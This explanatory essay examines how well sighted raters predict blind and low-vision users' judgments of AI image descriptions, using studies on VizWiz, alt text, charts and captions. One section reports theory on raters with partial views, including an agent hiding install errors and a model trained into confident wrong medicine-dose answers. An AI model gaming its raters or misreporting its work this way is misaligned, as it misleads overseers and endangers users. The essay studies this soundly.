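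The experts were sometimes more cautious than the crowd, often because they did not know the object. When a user asked what brand a pair of shoes was, three of the seven printed crowd answers were "vans" and two others named Keds. The expert replied that the photo was blurry and did not show the brand label. At least some of the crowd must have been wrong, but three matches are enough for "vans" to get full marks. The expert's reply would score zero as worded, and if shortened to "unanswerable" it would match only one of the seven answers.

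For these counts, Huh and colleagues had GPT-4 sort most of the answers' sentences by purpose, and treated an answer as a refusal if any sentence admitted that the describer could not answer. An expert who wrote "probably pasta sauce, but I can't read the label" would count as having declined. At least 18% of the expert answers to "unanswerable" questions contained both an attempt and an admission of failure. Some of the 99 answers may also be wrong, because experts could have answered even when the photo did not contain enough information.

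The disagreement matters most when researchers use the crowd's labels to test whether a model knows when to refuse. Huh and colleagues scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions that got a refusal. The experts scored 0.62. GPT-4V scored 0.73, and LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat and even BLIP-2 beat the experts once their prompts told them to refuse when a photo was unclear. The prompt probably brought the models closer to the point at which crowd workers give up, rather than making BLIP-2 a better judge of blurry photos than people who describe images for a living.

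Reducing answerability to yes or no also hides why a question can't be answered. If the photo is blurred, the user should hold the phone still and try again, but if the date is on the other side of the carton, a sharper photo of the same side won't help. The original VizWiz answers recorded these cases separately, as "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", but the yes-or-no label merges them, so training on it doesn't teach a model to tell them apart. In *VisAssist*, a benchmark of videos taken by visually impaired people, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that recent models still fail to distinguish missing information from poor capture quality, and that this leads to dangerous false answers.

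### Recent scores and challenges

Developers still test models against the crowd answers. The *Dataset Card for VizWiz-VQA* from lmms-eval provides 4,319 validation questions and 8,000 test questions, formatted for "one-click" evaluation of large models. The leading models of late 2026 do not seem to have public VizWiz scores, so recent scores come from much weaker open models. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists February 2026 scores of roughly 42 to 54 out of 100 for versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on a reduced validation set.

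These models score only slightly above the 47.5 from 2018. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, and a result from Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, suggests that the scoring method is a large part of why the scores are low. They gave several small models 50 VizWiz questions without any instructions on how to answer. Gemma3-4B had an accuracy of 0.376 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 0.602. When the researchers read the answers, they found that both models were consistently correct and made up very little. Their reading may have been generous, and 50 questions is a small sample, but an accuracy of 0.376 is hard to reconcile with consistently correct answers unless the metric marks many good ones as wrong.

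The organisers of VizWiz have added tasks that do not depend on the wording of an answer. They run a yearly workshop at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. VizWiz (2023) lists four challenges for that year: answering visual questions, locating the part of the photo that supports an answer, finding the most prominent object, and recognising objects from only a few examples. The workshop took place again in 2025 and 2026, but the conference's entries for those years, CVPR's *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2025) and *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2026), do not list the tasks. The 2026 subtitle mentions videos as well as images. EgoBlind, another recent set of questions from blind people, is also based on video.

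The task of locating the answer, known as answer grounding, was still open to entries when Azim and colleagues wrote their paper. A model marks the region of the photo that contains the answer, and the score compares this region, $P$, with the correct one, $G$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}.$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union", the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a model marks a region of the right size but shifts it sideways by half its width, the IoU is one third. The organisers keep the correct regions for the test photos secret so nobody can train on them.

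An app that can identify which part of the photo it relied on could help a blind user indirectly, by warning that the dosage came from the edge of the label or asking the user to move the camera to the left. Sighted annotators are a sensible choice for this task because the user cannot check the marked region. The annotators' views on how long an answer should be do not affect the score.

Azim and colleagues measured IoUs between 0.30 and 0.45 on the validation photos for Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For most of these results, they hid different segments of a photo and marked the ones that changed the model's answer most. A separate program divided the photo into segments, and replacing it with a better one raised Gemma's IoU from 0.38 to 0.45, though the settings also differed slightly. The researchers therefore do not attribute the low scores to the models alone.

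## Experiments that compare blind and sighted ratings

Between 2021 and 2024, three research teams had blind and sighted people judge the same texts. The two groups' ratings of image descriptions in Wikipedia articles correlated at about 0.5. For charts, sighted readers valued commentary that most blind readers rejected. For answers to VizWiz questions, both groups ranked the same two sources above a third but differed on how relevant and believable the answers were.

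### Pictures in Wikipedia articles

Kreiss and colleagues used 18 images and 17 Wikipedia articles, and paired each image with three articles. A photo of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on roofs, building materials and the Christian cross. Sighted crowd workers saw an article with its image and described the image for people who could not see it. They got no advice on what to include. Their 272 descriptions averaged 25 words, and the shortest was 13 characters.

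In a separate study, 59 sighted crowd workers rated these descriptions. The researchers then gave the 68 descriptions with the most ratings to 16 BLV people. Each rated 17, so every description got four BLV ratings. Everyone read the article before answering five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Sighted raters then saw the image and could change their answers to four of the questions.

For each question, the researchers averaged the ratings of each description within each group and correlated the averages. The accessible web version of the paper by Kreiss and colleagues gives the results in words:

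| Question | Correlation before sighted raters saw the image | Correlation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How good is the description overall? | About 0.5 | Slightly lower |
| How well does it help you imagine the image? | About 0.5 | Not asked |
| How well does it capture relevant information? | Above 0.6 | Slightly lower |
| How much irrelevant information does it add? | About 0.5 | Slightly lower |
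| How well does the image fit the article? | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Seeing the image made a clear difference only to the last question, whether the image belonged in the article. Before sighted raters saw the image, both groups had to guess from the article and the description, and their guesses were similar. The image then gave sighted raters information that BLV raters did not have.

Kreiss and colleagues also used a regression to predict BLV people's overall ratings from their answers about imaginability, relevance and irrelevance. With the predictors on a common scale, imaginability had a weight of 0.42 and relevance 0.44, so they mattered about equally. A vivid description of the church could therefore get a poor rating in the article on roofs if it left out the roof. The sighted ratings showed the same pattern. This is good news for anyone who relies on sighted raters, since it suggests that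 they too reward relevance to the page when they can see it.

BLV raters tended to give longer descriptions higher overall, imaginability and relevance ratings, while sighted raters' answers to these questions did not correlate significantly with length. Length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in BLV ratings. Both groups thought that longer descriptions contained more irrelevant information, though the correlation was somewhat stronger among sighted raters (−0.47, against −0.28 for BLV raters).

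The difference is plausible but not firmly established. A correlation that is significant in one group but not in the other does not prove that the groups differ, and with only 68 descriptions, the gap between −0.47 and −0.28 could be due to chance. More careful writers may also have written longer descriptions, in which case BLV raters were partly rewarding that care.

It is unclear whether the sighted raters judged the descriptions for themselves or on behalf of blind readers. They had read about image accessibility at the start, so they knew what the descriptions were for. But one question asked how good a description seemed, which could mean good for the rater or for a blind reader, and another asked how well it helped the rater imagine the image. Kreiss and colleagues suggest that the lack of a length effect in the sighted ratings may come from the popular advice to keep descriptions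 short. If so, some sighted raters were judging on behalf of blind people and were mistaken about what they want.

### Why a high correlation can hide reversed choices

An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls the two groups' ratings "highly correlated". It reports Kreiss's view that this will help developers, who often need more data than the small BLV population can supply. But a correlation can be misleading about how often the two groups would pick different texts, which is what matters for training on preference labels.

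Suppose each group rates five descriptions, with these averages:

| Description | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sighted raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Blind raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

To get the correlation, subtract the mean of 3 from every rating, multiply the two results for each description, add up the products and divide by the total variation:

$$r = \frac{(-2)(-2) + (-1)(-1) + (0)(0) + (1)(2) + (2)(1)}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9.$$

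The blind and sighted ratings are very highly correlated, and the two groups agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs of descriptions. But they disagree about which description is best. An app that always showed the sighted raters' favourite would show E, although blind users prefer D.

The correlation also depends on how much the descriptions differ in quality. It is 0.9 across all five descriptions, but 0.5 for C, D and E alone and −1 for D and E alone. Kreiss and colleagues note that their descriptions ranged from very poor to very good. A team training a model usually compares several texts from that model, which are much closer in quality, so most of its pairs look more like D and E than A and E. Blind and sighted raters would probably agree less on those pairs than a correlation from the full range suggests.

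If both groups' ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is a simple formula for the chance that they put two randomly chosen descriptions in the same order:

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the blind and sighted group averages would agree on 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, and would favor different descriptions in the remaining third. Agreement would be about 70% at a correlation of 0.6 and only 86% at 0.9.

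Some of these reversals come from noise. Each BLV average rests on four people, and a different four would have given somewhat different averages. Noise makes the measured correlation lower than the true one:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{BLV}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{sighted}}}.$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the averages that would show up again with new raters. If it were 0.7 in both groups, which is a guess, a measured correlation of 0.5 would imply a true one of about 0.71, and the groups would agree on 75% of pairs. The measured correlation also has sampling error. With 68 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 0.66.

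It is fairer to compare sighted raters with how well one group of BLV raters predicts another than with perfect agreement. If the ratings of two groups of four BLV people also correlate at only 0.5, then sighted raters predict BLV ratings about as well as anyone could. Kreiss and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could estimate this correlation, though they would have only four ratings per description to split between two groups.

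Random and consistent disagreements also affect training differently. If sighted raters reverse some pairs at random, the errors largely cancel out over thousands of labels, but if they undervalue longer descriptions in every batch, the model learns to do the same. Two datasets could therefore both correlate at 0.7 with blind users' ratings and still produce quite different models.

### Four levels of chart description

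*Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (Lundgard and Satyanarayan, 2021) reports the clearest consistent disagreement between blind and sighted raters. Lundgard and Satyanarayan sorted 2,147 sentences about charts into four levels, then asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people which level was most useful. The examples below paraphrase a description of a scatter plot of life expectancy.

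| Level | Example | Blind readers | Sighted readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. How the chart is built | The vertical axis shows women's life expectancy, from 40 to 90 years. | Less useful | Less useful |
| 2. Statistics and comparisons | In low-income countries, men live 60 years on average and women 65. | More useful | Less useful |
| 3. Trends and patterns | Low-income countries are more scattered than high-income ones. | More useful | More useful |
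| 4. Context and explanation | People in poor countries probably die earlier because of worse access to healthcare and food. | Less useful | More useful |

The study used 15 charts, each with four texts, one from each level. Participants ranked the four texts without knowing about the levels. Each blind participant ranked the texts for all 15 charts and each sighted participant for five, which gave 450 complete rankings from each group. The type, topic and difficulty of the chart made no significant difference.

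The written comments explain why the groups disagreed about level 4. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers (63%) firmly opposed including the describer's interpretation or commentary. One wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates", and another wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone's analysis. Among the 90 sighted readers, 37 (41%) favored including it, often because they liked a description that told a story, and only four (4%) said it should be left out. With only 30 blind readers, the true share opposed could easily be anywhere from 45% to 78%, but even 45% is far above the sighted share.

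The objection seems to be that a describer's opinion replaces the reader's own. Blind people in other studies have welcomed some information from outside the image, such as the name of a person or fabric taken from the web page. A name helps the reader understand a photo, but an explanation of why share prices fell can be wrong even if the describer read the chart correctly.

Both groups were split on level 1. Most people ranked it least useful, but it came first in 101 of the 450 blind rankings and 87 of the sighted ones. Twelve of the blind readers said the best description would combine several levels. One called the level 1 texts "almost useless" alone, and another said that adding them to level 2 or 3 would make a great description. The low ranking doesn't mean that a model should leave out the axes, because an average of 60 years means little to someone who doesn't know what the chart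 measures.

Sighted readers in this study came close to reporting their own preferences. They had to imagine coming across the chart in, for example, an academic paper, and then judge what would be "most useful to include in a textual description". The question did not specify who the description was for. Blind readers got an extra note explaining that their screen reader could not access the chart.

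The sighted readers could also see the chart. They learned nothing new from a text that repeated its axes and highest point, but they did learn something from an explanation. The reversal between levels 2 and 4 may therefore reflect access to the chart more than sighted people's taste. Hiding the chart from half of the sighted readers would have tested this. The cause may not matter much to a team that hires sighted contractors, because contractors normally see the image too. If contractors compared a level 2 text with a level 4 text and answered as these readers did, a model trained on their labels would learn to give blind people the commentary most of them did not want.

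### Answers to VizWiz questions

Huh and colleagues separated access to the image from the rater's own sight more carefully. They asked 20 BLV and 20 sighted people to judge answers from expert describers, GPT-4V and a Gemini model from the same period. There were four conditions:

- BLV raters with only the question and the answer.
- BLV raters who also heard a crowd worker's description of the photo.
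- Sighted raters with only the question and the answer.
- Sighted raters who also saw the photo.

Participants first ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions. They then rated 36 answers from 1 to 3 on relevance, helpfulness, fluency and plausibility. Sighted raters who could see the photo were able to check the answers, so they judged correctness instead of plausibility.

| Judgment | Main result |
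| --- | --- |
| Overall ranking | All four groups ranked the experts and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because their answers contained more information. |
| Relevance | BLV raters preferred Gemini's shorter answers to GPT-4V's. |
| Helpfulness | Sighted raters with the photo rated Gemini significantly below the other two, because some of its information was wrong. |
| Plausibility | BLV raters gave high ratings to all three sources, averaging 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. |
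| Correctness | Sighted raters with the photo rated Gemini significantly below the other two. |

Huh and colleagues conclude that sighted people who judge without the image are "not a strong proxy" for the preferences of blind and low-vision (BLV) people, though their discussion leaves out fluency. BLV raters were more likely to find incorrect answers plausible, and they gave lower relevance ratings to answers with unnecessary details. For example, GPT-4V sometimes described what was around a shirt when the user had asked only about its colour. It also often began by saying that the photo was blurry. BLV raters found this repetitive, since they often took blurry photos, and thought it useful only when it explained why the model could not answer.

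Whether sighted raters are good enough depends on the decision. A company choosing between GPT-4V and Gemini would have picked GPT-4V using any of the four groups' rankings. But sighted raters would have been less useful for making GPT-4V's answers shorter, because the extra details bothered them less.

This experiment is also the clearest case of raters judging on behalf of others. The researchers told participants to consider how well each answer would help someone who could not see the image. The BLV raters were proxies too, because other people had asked the questions.

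Each answer may have had only one rater per condition. If the researchers divided each group evenly between its two conditions, each condition had ten people. Ten people rating 36 answers each gives 360 ratings, which is also the number of answers in the study. One rating per answer is enough to compare averages for the three sources, but not to tell whether BLV and sighted people agree about a particular answer.

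### What changes when sighted raters can't see the image

The two studies with a no-image condition seem to differ on how much seeing the image matters. In the Wikipedia study, seeing the image barely changed how well sighted ratings matched BLV ratings, except on whether the image fitted the article. In the VizWiz study, sighted people who saw the photo penalised Gemini's mistakes.

The results most likely differ because the texts contained different numbers of errors. Seeing the photo can lower a rater's opinion of a text only if something in the text is wrong or missing. In the Wikipedia study, people had written the descriptions while looking at the images, so the image rarely exposed a serious mistake. In the VizWiz study, two of the three sources were AI models from 2023 that often made things up, especially when the photo was poor. The Wikipedia study's design may also have contributed,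 because its sighted raters could see their first ratings when they rated again and may not have bothered to change them.

Current models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, so seeing the image should matter less for most ratings, though not for catching the mistakes that remain.

Sighted raters in the VizWiz study differed from blind and low-vision (BLV) raters on relevance and plausibility even when they could not see the image. BLV people who use these tools every day know how tiresome a repeated remark about blur becomes, but a sighted person who reads 36 answers in one session is unlikely to learn this.

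In the fourth condition, BLV raters hear a description of the photo, which gives them less information than seeing it would. They have only the details that a crowd worker chose to mention, some of which may be wrong, while a sighted rater can check any detail against the photo. From the description, a BLV rater could learn that an answer about a cat belongs to a photo of a dog, but could seldom determine whether a label lists 100 mg or 200 mg.

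A team could ask sighted raters to judge whether a description is useful before they see the photo, then show them the photo and have them mark any errors. The team would still need to check the usefulness ratings against those of blind and low-vision people, particularly on length and unnecessary detail.

### Recruitment, education and pay

Sight was not the only difference between the groups in these studies.

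| | Kreiss and colleagues | Lundgard and Satyanarayan | Huh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind or BLV raters | 16, through mailing lists for BLV people | 30, through friends in the blind community and Twitter | 20 |
| Sighted raters | 59, from Mechanical Turk | 90, from Prolific, another site for online studies | 20 |
| Pay for blind or BLV raters | $30 to $50 an hour | $50 an hour | Based on market rates |
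| Pay for sighted raters | $12.30 to $18.45 an hour | $10 to $12 an hour | Based on market rates |
| Length of a session | 1.5 to 2.5 hours for most BLV raters, 20 to 30 minutes for most sighted ones | About 1 hour for blind raters, 20 minutes for sighted ones | 1.5 hours |

The higher pay was reasonable because blind participants are harder to find, many crowd work sites are inaccessible to them, and in the Wikipedia study they also answered five open-ended questions about each description. But better-paid people who had to explain their ratings may have read more carefully. The sighted workers got a fixed $6.15, so every long description lowered their hourly pay, which could make them like long descriptions less for reasons unrelated to sight. BLV raters rated long descriptions higher even though they also got a fixed sum and presumably spent more time on these descriptions because they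 could not skim, which makes their preference for length more convincing.

Education is a bigger problem for the chart study. Sixty percent of the blind readers had a bachelor's degree, compared with 40% of the sighted readers, another 42% of whom had a high school diploma. People with more education may be more comfortable with averages and less interested in having them explained. Both groups rated their understanding of statistics similarly (5.9 out of 7 for blind readers and 5.7 for sighted readers), which makes this explanation less likely, but self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. Comparing only the readers with degrees would be a simple check.

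The blind samples were also unusual. Lundgard and Satyanarayan required participants to be proficient with a screen reader. Only one of the 16 BLV people in the Wikipedia study had low vision. Of the 20 in the VizWiz study, 16 were totally blind and 16 had been visually impaired from birth. So these studies provide little evidence about people with low vision or people who lost their sight later in life, some of whom might want descriptions to include the colours and lighting that others consider clutter.

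I would put the most weight on the disagreement about commentary on charts because it is so large. I would put less on the size of any correlation or on the length effect from the Wikipedia study, which could change quite a lot with another 16 people. The studies don't establish whether sighted people do better when told to judge on behalf of blind people. The sharpest reversal came from the study that did not tell them to, but the studies also used different texts and questions. A better test would ask the same sighted people to rate the same descriptions both for themselves and on behalf of blind people, as some health questionnaires do with carers.

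### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies have given blind and sighted raters different tasks. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested audio descriptions that have to fit into the pauses in YouTube videos. Eight sighted raters scored descriptions of 42 videos on 11 qualities, including accuracy and timing. Seven blind and low-vision people each listened to four videos with two versions of the descriptions, one from Gemini 2.5 Flash and one written jointly by blind and sighted professionals.

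BLV listeners preferred the professional version to Gemini's in 15 of 28 comparisons. They rated the professional version significantly higher for overall satisfaction and perceived accuracy, but rated the two nearly equal on quality, clarity and objectivity. Sighted raters thought Gemini came close to the professionals on accuracy and timing, but marked it down because its descriptions overlapped with speech in the video. The BLV listeners didn't hear this overlap because their video player cut off a description as soon as someone spoke. They heard sentences stop halfway instead, and gave lower ratings for clarity.

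Venugopalan and colleagues chose these roles because sighted people can check a description against the picture, while blind and low-vision (BLV) people can judge whether it works without the picture. This design makes sense for improving a product, but it cannot show whether sighted raters would have predicted the BLV listeners' ratings, because the two groups were given different material and answered different questions.

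Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, similarly gave blind and low-vision (BLV) people and sighted annotators different things to judge in descriptions of streets. BLV people judged how safe they felt with a description and how able to act on it. The researchers thought sighted annotators could not authentically judge these experiences, so they had the annotators check things like directions, distances and hazards. But the sighted annotators also scored whether descriptions were sufficient and concise, and BLV participants themselves had disagreed about how to balance the two. Sightation, a 2025 dataset of diagram descriptions, comes closer to a direct comparison because it has ratings from both sighted and blind teachers.

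*VideoA11y* (2025), a project on video descriptions, switched from a 5-point rating scale to a 10-point one after BLV people in a pilot said five points were too few to express the differences they noticed. The Wikipedia study used five points and the VizWiz study three. On a 3-point scale, a good answer and an excellent one may both get a 3, so the ratings can't show whether blind and sighted people disagree about which is better. Rankings avoid this problem, but they don't show how much better the preferred answer is.

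### When more detail helps

The findings on length look inconsistent at first:

| Material | What BLV people thought of longer or more detailed texts |
| --- | --- |
| Images in Wikipedia articles | They tended to rate longer descriptions higher. |
| Questions about photos | They usually preferred an expert's long answer to a crowd worker's word or two, except when the question was about one attribute. They found some of GPT-4V's extra details irrelevant. |
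| Charts | They valued statistics and trends, but most did not want commentary. |
| Streets | They disagreed about how much detail to include. |
| YouTube videos | Several preferred more detail for action and travel, and less for vlogs with a lot of talking. |

This is partly because "longer" means different things in different studies. The Wikipedia descriptions averaged 25 words and some had only two or three, so a longer one often added something basic. GPT-4V's answers to VizWiz questions averaged 73 words. The same person could reasonably want more words than the shortest Wikipedia descriptions had and fewer than the average GPT-4V answer.

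BLV raters in the Wikipedia study also gave lower overall ratings to descriptions with more irrelevant information. Length correlated only weakly with irrelevance, so a long description could rate well if most of it was relevant. Participants in the street study wanted a brief overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings to watch out for cars of little use.

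The task also matters, because a describer answering a user's question has been told what the user wants to know, while one describing an image in an article has to cover several interests the reader might have.

A rough calculation shows how this could change the best length. Suppose an extra detail takes four seconds to hear, and asking for it later would take 15 seconds. Including it saves time on average if more than 4/15 of listeners, or about 27%, would otherwise ask. That many would probably ask for the expiry date on a milk carton, but probably not about the table behind it. Readers of alt text on a web page usually can't ask, so leaving out something they need does more harm, and it makes sense to include details that fewer people want. A video description also has to fit into a pause, or it covers the dialogue or gets cut off.

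These numbers are made up, and they leave out the effort of listening and the pleasure some people take in detail. But they suggest that asking raters whether they prefer short or long descriptions is too general. Researchers could instead take one description, add either a relevant sentence or an irrelevant one of the same length, and have blind and sighted people rate all three versions. If the groups differed only on the irrelevant sentence, a team could correct for the difference by asking BLV raters which kinds of detail to drop. If sighted raters also didn't rate the description higher with the relevant sentence, training on their labels would teach models to leave out information that blind readers want.

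## Judging accuracy without seeing the image

Blind raters may know better than sighted ones which details belong in a description, but they usually can't check whether those details are true. A wrong medicine dose can sound plausible to someone who has only the text. This is the best argument for having sighted people judge accuracy, and experiments with blind and low-vision people support it.

### Trust in computer-generated captions

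In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied how people react to wrong captions. They first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with images that Microsoft's software had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that captions could contain mistakes, and some captions opened with a disclaimer such as "I am not really confident".

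Participants mostly believed the captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman decided the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She had told the researchers she only half trusted the captions and always asked her daughter about an image before sharing it, yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one.

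MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired people, who each read ten captioned tweets. Each person got one of four wordings, which used either numbers or words to stress either the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") or the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat").

| Average rating | Wording stressed being right | Wording stressed being wrong |
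| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in captions that did not fit the tweet (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| How much those captions helped people understand the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How much captions that fitted the tweet helped (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Stressing possible error made people more sceptical of the four badly fitting captions, all of which were at least partly wrong. Warnings phrased in numbers and in words worked about equally well. The effects are small, though, and the statistical tests seem to have treated each person's four ratings as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. A disclaimer is also only as reliable as the software's estimate of its own accuracy, and the software gave a 98% chance that a photo of an alligator crossing a golf course showed a horse.

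### Plausible answers and correct answers

Because BLV raters in the VizWiz rating experiment by Huh and colleagues couldn't check answers against the photos, they found all three sources plausible (0.84 out of 1 on average), while sighted raters with the photos marked Gemini down for errors. A rater can reasonably find a wrong answer plausible, but that rating is little help in deciding which model to trust.

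Another test in the same paper suggests what the BLV raters were missing. On questions that crowd workers had marked as unanswerable, GPT-4V responded 82% of the time that it could not answer, compared with 57% for the experts and 14% for Gemini. BLV raters said in interviews that detail made an answer more believable and expressions of uncertainty made it less believable. GPT-4V and the experts gave more detail but also expressed more doubt, often because the photo was poor. Gemini's answers expressed little doubt, and BLV raters trusted them even though they were short and had little detail.

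BLV raters still ranked GPT-4V and the experts above Gemini overall, so this did not determine which answers they liked best. The risk is greatest when a team asks BLV raters which answer is more accurate or trustworthy and then trains on their judgments.

### How labels can reward a confident guess

Suppose a user photographs a medicine bottle and asks how strong the tablets are. The label is blurred, and the model's best reading has a 60% chance of being right. The model can hedge ("It looks like 100 mg, but the label is blurred, so please check") or give a definite answer ("These are 100 mg tablets").

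In an example with made-up numbers, a definite answer is worth 2 points to the user if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. A hedged answer is worth 1 if it is right, because the user still has to check it, and 0 if it is wrong, because the check catches the mistake. A rater without the photo assumes that 85% of definite answers and 60% of hedged ones are right.

| Answer | Worth to the user | Score from a rater without the photo |
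| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | 0.6 |
| Definite and right | 2 | 1.4 |
| Definite and wrong | −2 | 1.4 |

The 1.4 comes from $0.85 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 2$. The rater gives 1.4 to both right and wrong answers because they look the same without the photo.

If the tablets are 100 mg and the rater compares the hedged answer above with "These are 200 mg tablets", the wrong answer leads by 0.8 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula 69% of such raters choose it. Raters who could read the true strength would put the hedged answer 3 points ahead, and 95% of them would choose it.

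Training on many such labels from raters without the photo could then go as follows:

1. The raters usually choose the more definite answer, whether or not it is right.
2. The reward model, or DPO directly, picks up on the definite tone, because tone predicts the raters' choices and truth does not.
3. The description model stops hedging and presents a reading that is right 60% of the time as a fact. Its average score rises from 0.6 to 1.4, while its average worth to the user falls from 0.6 to 0.4.
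4. The raters' assumption that 85% of definite answers are right is now badly out of date, but they never see the photos and so have no reason to change it. The next batch of labels repeats the mistake.

A sighted rater can help even when the label is too blurred to read, because they can see that a definite answer has no basis. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models as judges of assistants for visually impaired people, counts a definite answer to a blurry or ambiguous image as a failure. Another failure it lists is irrelevant content that makes the user listen for longer, which a blind rater could notice from the question and answer alone.

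Sighted raters may not look closely at the image, however. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback caused many of the false answers GPT-4o gave in their diary study, because people reward answers that sound helpful and dislike "I am unsure". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the raters who taught GPT-4o to guess were presumably mostly sighted.

### The theory of raters who see only part of the situation

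Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their setup, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better on average under that belief. The training method treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything.

Write $G(s)$ for the true value of an outcome $s$, $O(s)$ for the part of it that the rater sees, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ for the probability that the rater then gives to each possible outcome $s'$. The value that the rater perceives is

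$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The last column of the medicine table shows this sum. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average $G$.

The main theorem covers cases where the behaviour that looks best to raters is not truly the best, and the truly best one does not look best. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the one that training finds must then show at least one of two faults:

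- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate it by more, and it looks better to them as a result.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate it by less, but its true value is lower.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages so that a failed installation looks successful, or it can prove that it did the work by filling the log with details the rater would rather not read.

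The medicine example is a case of deceptive inflation, though "deceptive" does not require intent here, and the model may have misread the label. On average, raters overestimate hedged answers by 0.24 points and definite ones by 1.36. An example of overjustification would be a description that lists the colour of the label and the shape of the cap to convince the rater that the model had read the photo properly. The extra detail takes up the user's time, and the BLV raters' trust in detailed answers suggests that training could reward it.

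The theorem applies to both DPO and training with a reward model. But it describes the exact optimum with unlimited data and does not predict how much harm a real training run would do. The accompanying experiments used tiny simulated tasks.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could partly correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, a method that took the rater's limited view into account found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these to luck. Sometimes the labels do not contain the necessary information. A score of 1.4 for definite answers is equally consistent with a user who values right answers at 2 and wrong ones at −2, and with a user who values both at 1.4 and so doesn't care whether the dose is right. A developer could not tell these two users apart by collecting more labels of the same kind,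 but could ask them.

### How blind people find errors

Blind people check what apps tell them against what they already know and what their other senses tell them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about how they check AI tools. Many tried the tools first on things they already knew. One person tested Be My AI in a familiar bar and found that it named brands the bar did not sell. Another app suggested that a package was an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the package's owner could feel that it was corn on the cob. People also shook cans, felt the fabric of shirts, and learned common misreadings such as "dot corn" for "dot com". When a mistake could be serious, some asked a sighted person they trusted.

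These checks can fail. One app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of 1 October when the date was 10 January, and the wrong date sounded plausible. Trying a second app did not always help. One person got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and wondered whether the object was either.

Most of these methods also require the object itself, so a blind rater can't, for example, shake a can that a stranger photographed. The checks therefore support asking users about their own photos, once they have had time to find out what was in them. They are much weaker evidence that hired blind raters could judge accuracy for other people's photos.

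Comparing descriptions from several models does work with a stranger's photo. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 BLV people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. For each image, participants got a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a combined version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed.

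| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Total flags on claims that were wrong or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Total false alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

False alarms became more common, but correct flags increased at least as fast. Of the flags that weren't matters of opinion or irrelevant comments, 78% were correct with a single description and 88% with the combined version. The improvement is probably smaller than the difference in raw counts, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one does. The researchers also told participants to look for errors, which people in a hurry may not do.

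With a single description, participants mostly flagged missing details, but they also flagged five claims because the wording sounded unsure. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although the models had made many factual errors about that chart. With several descriptions, nearly all flags came from inconsistencies. Some of these were false alarms. For example, one participant doubted a correct figure for Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

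Comparison fails when the models make the same mistake. Suppose each of three models misreads 20% of labels. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from glare or a fold that misleads all three in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer for 10% of labels, and their agreement will make that answer more convincing.

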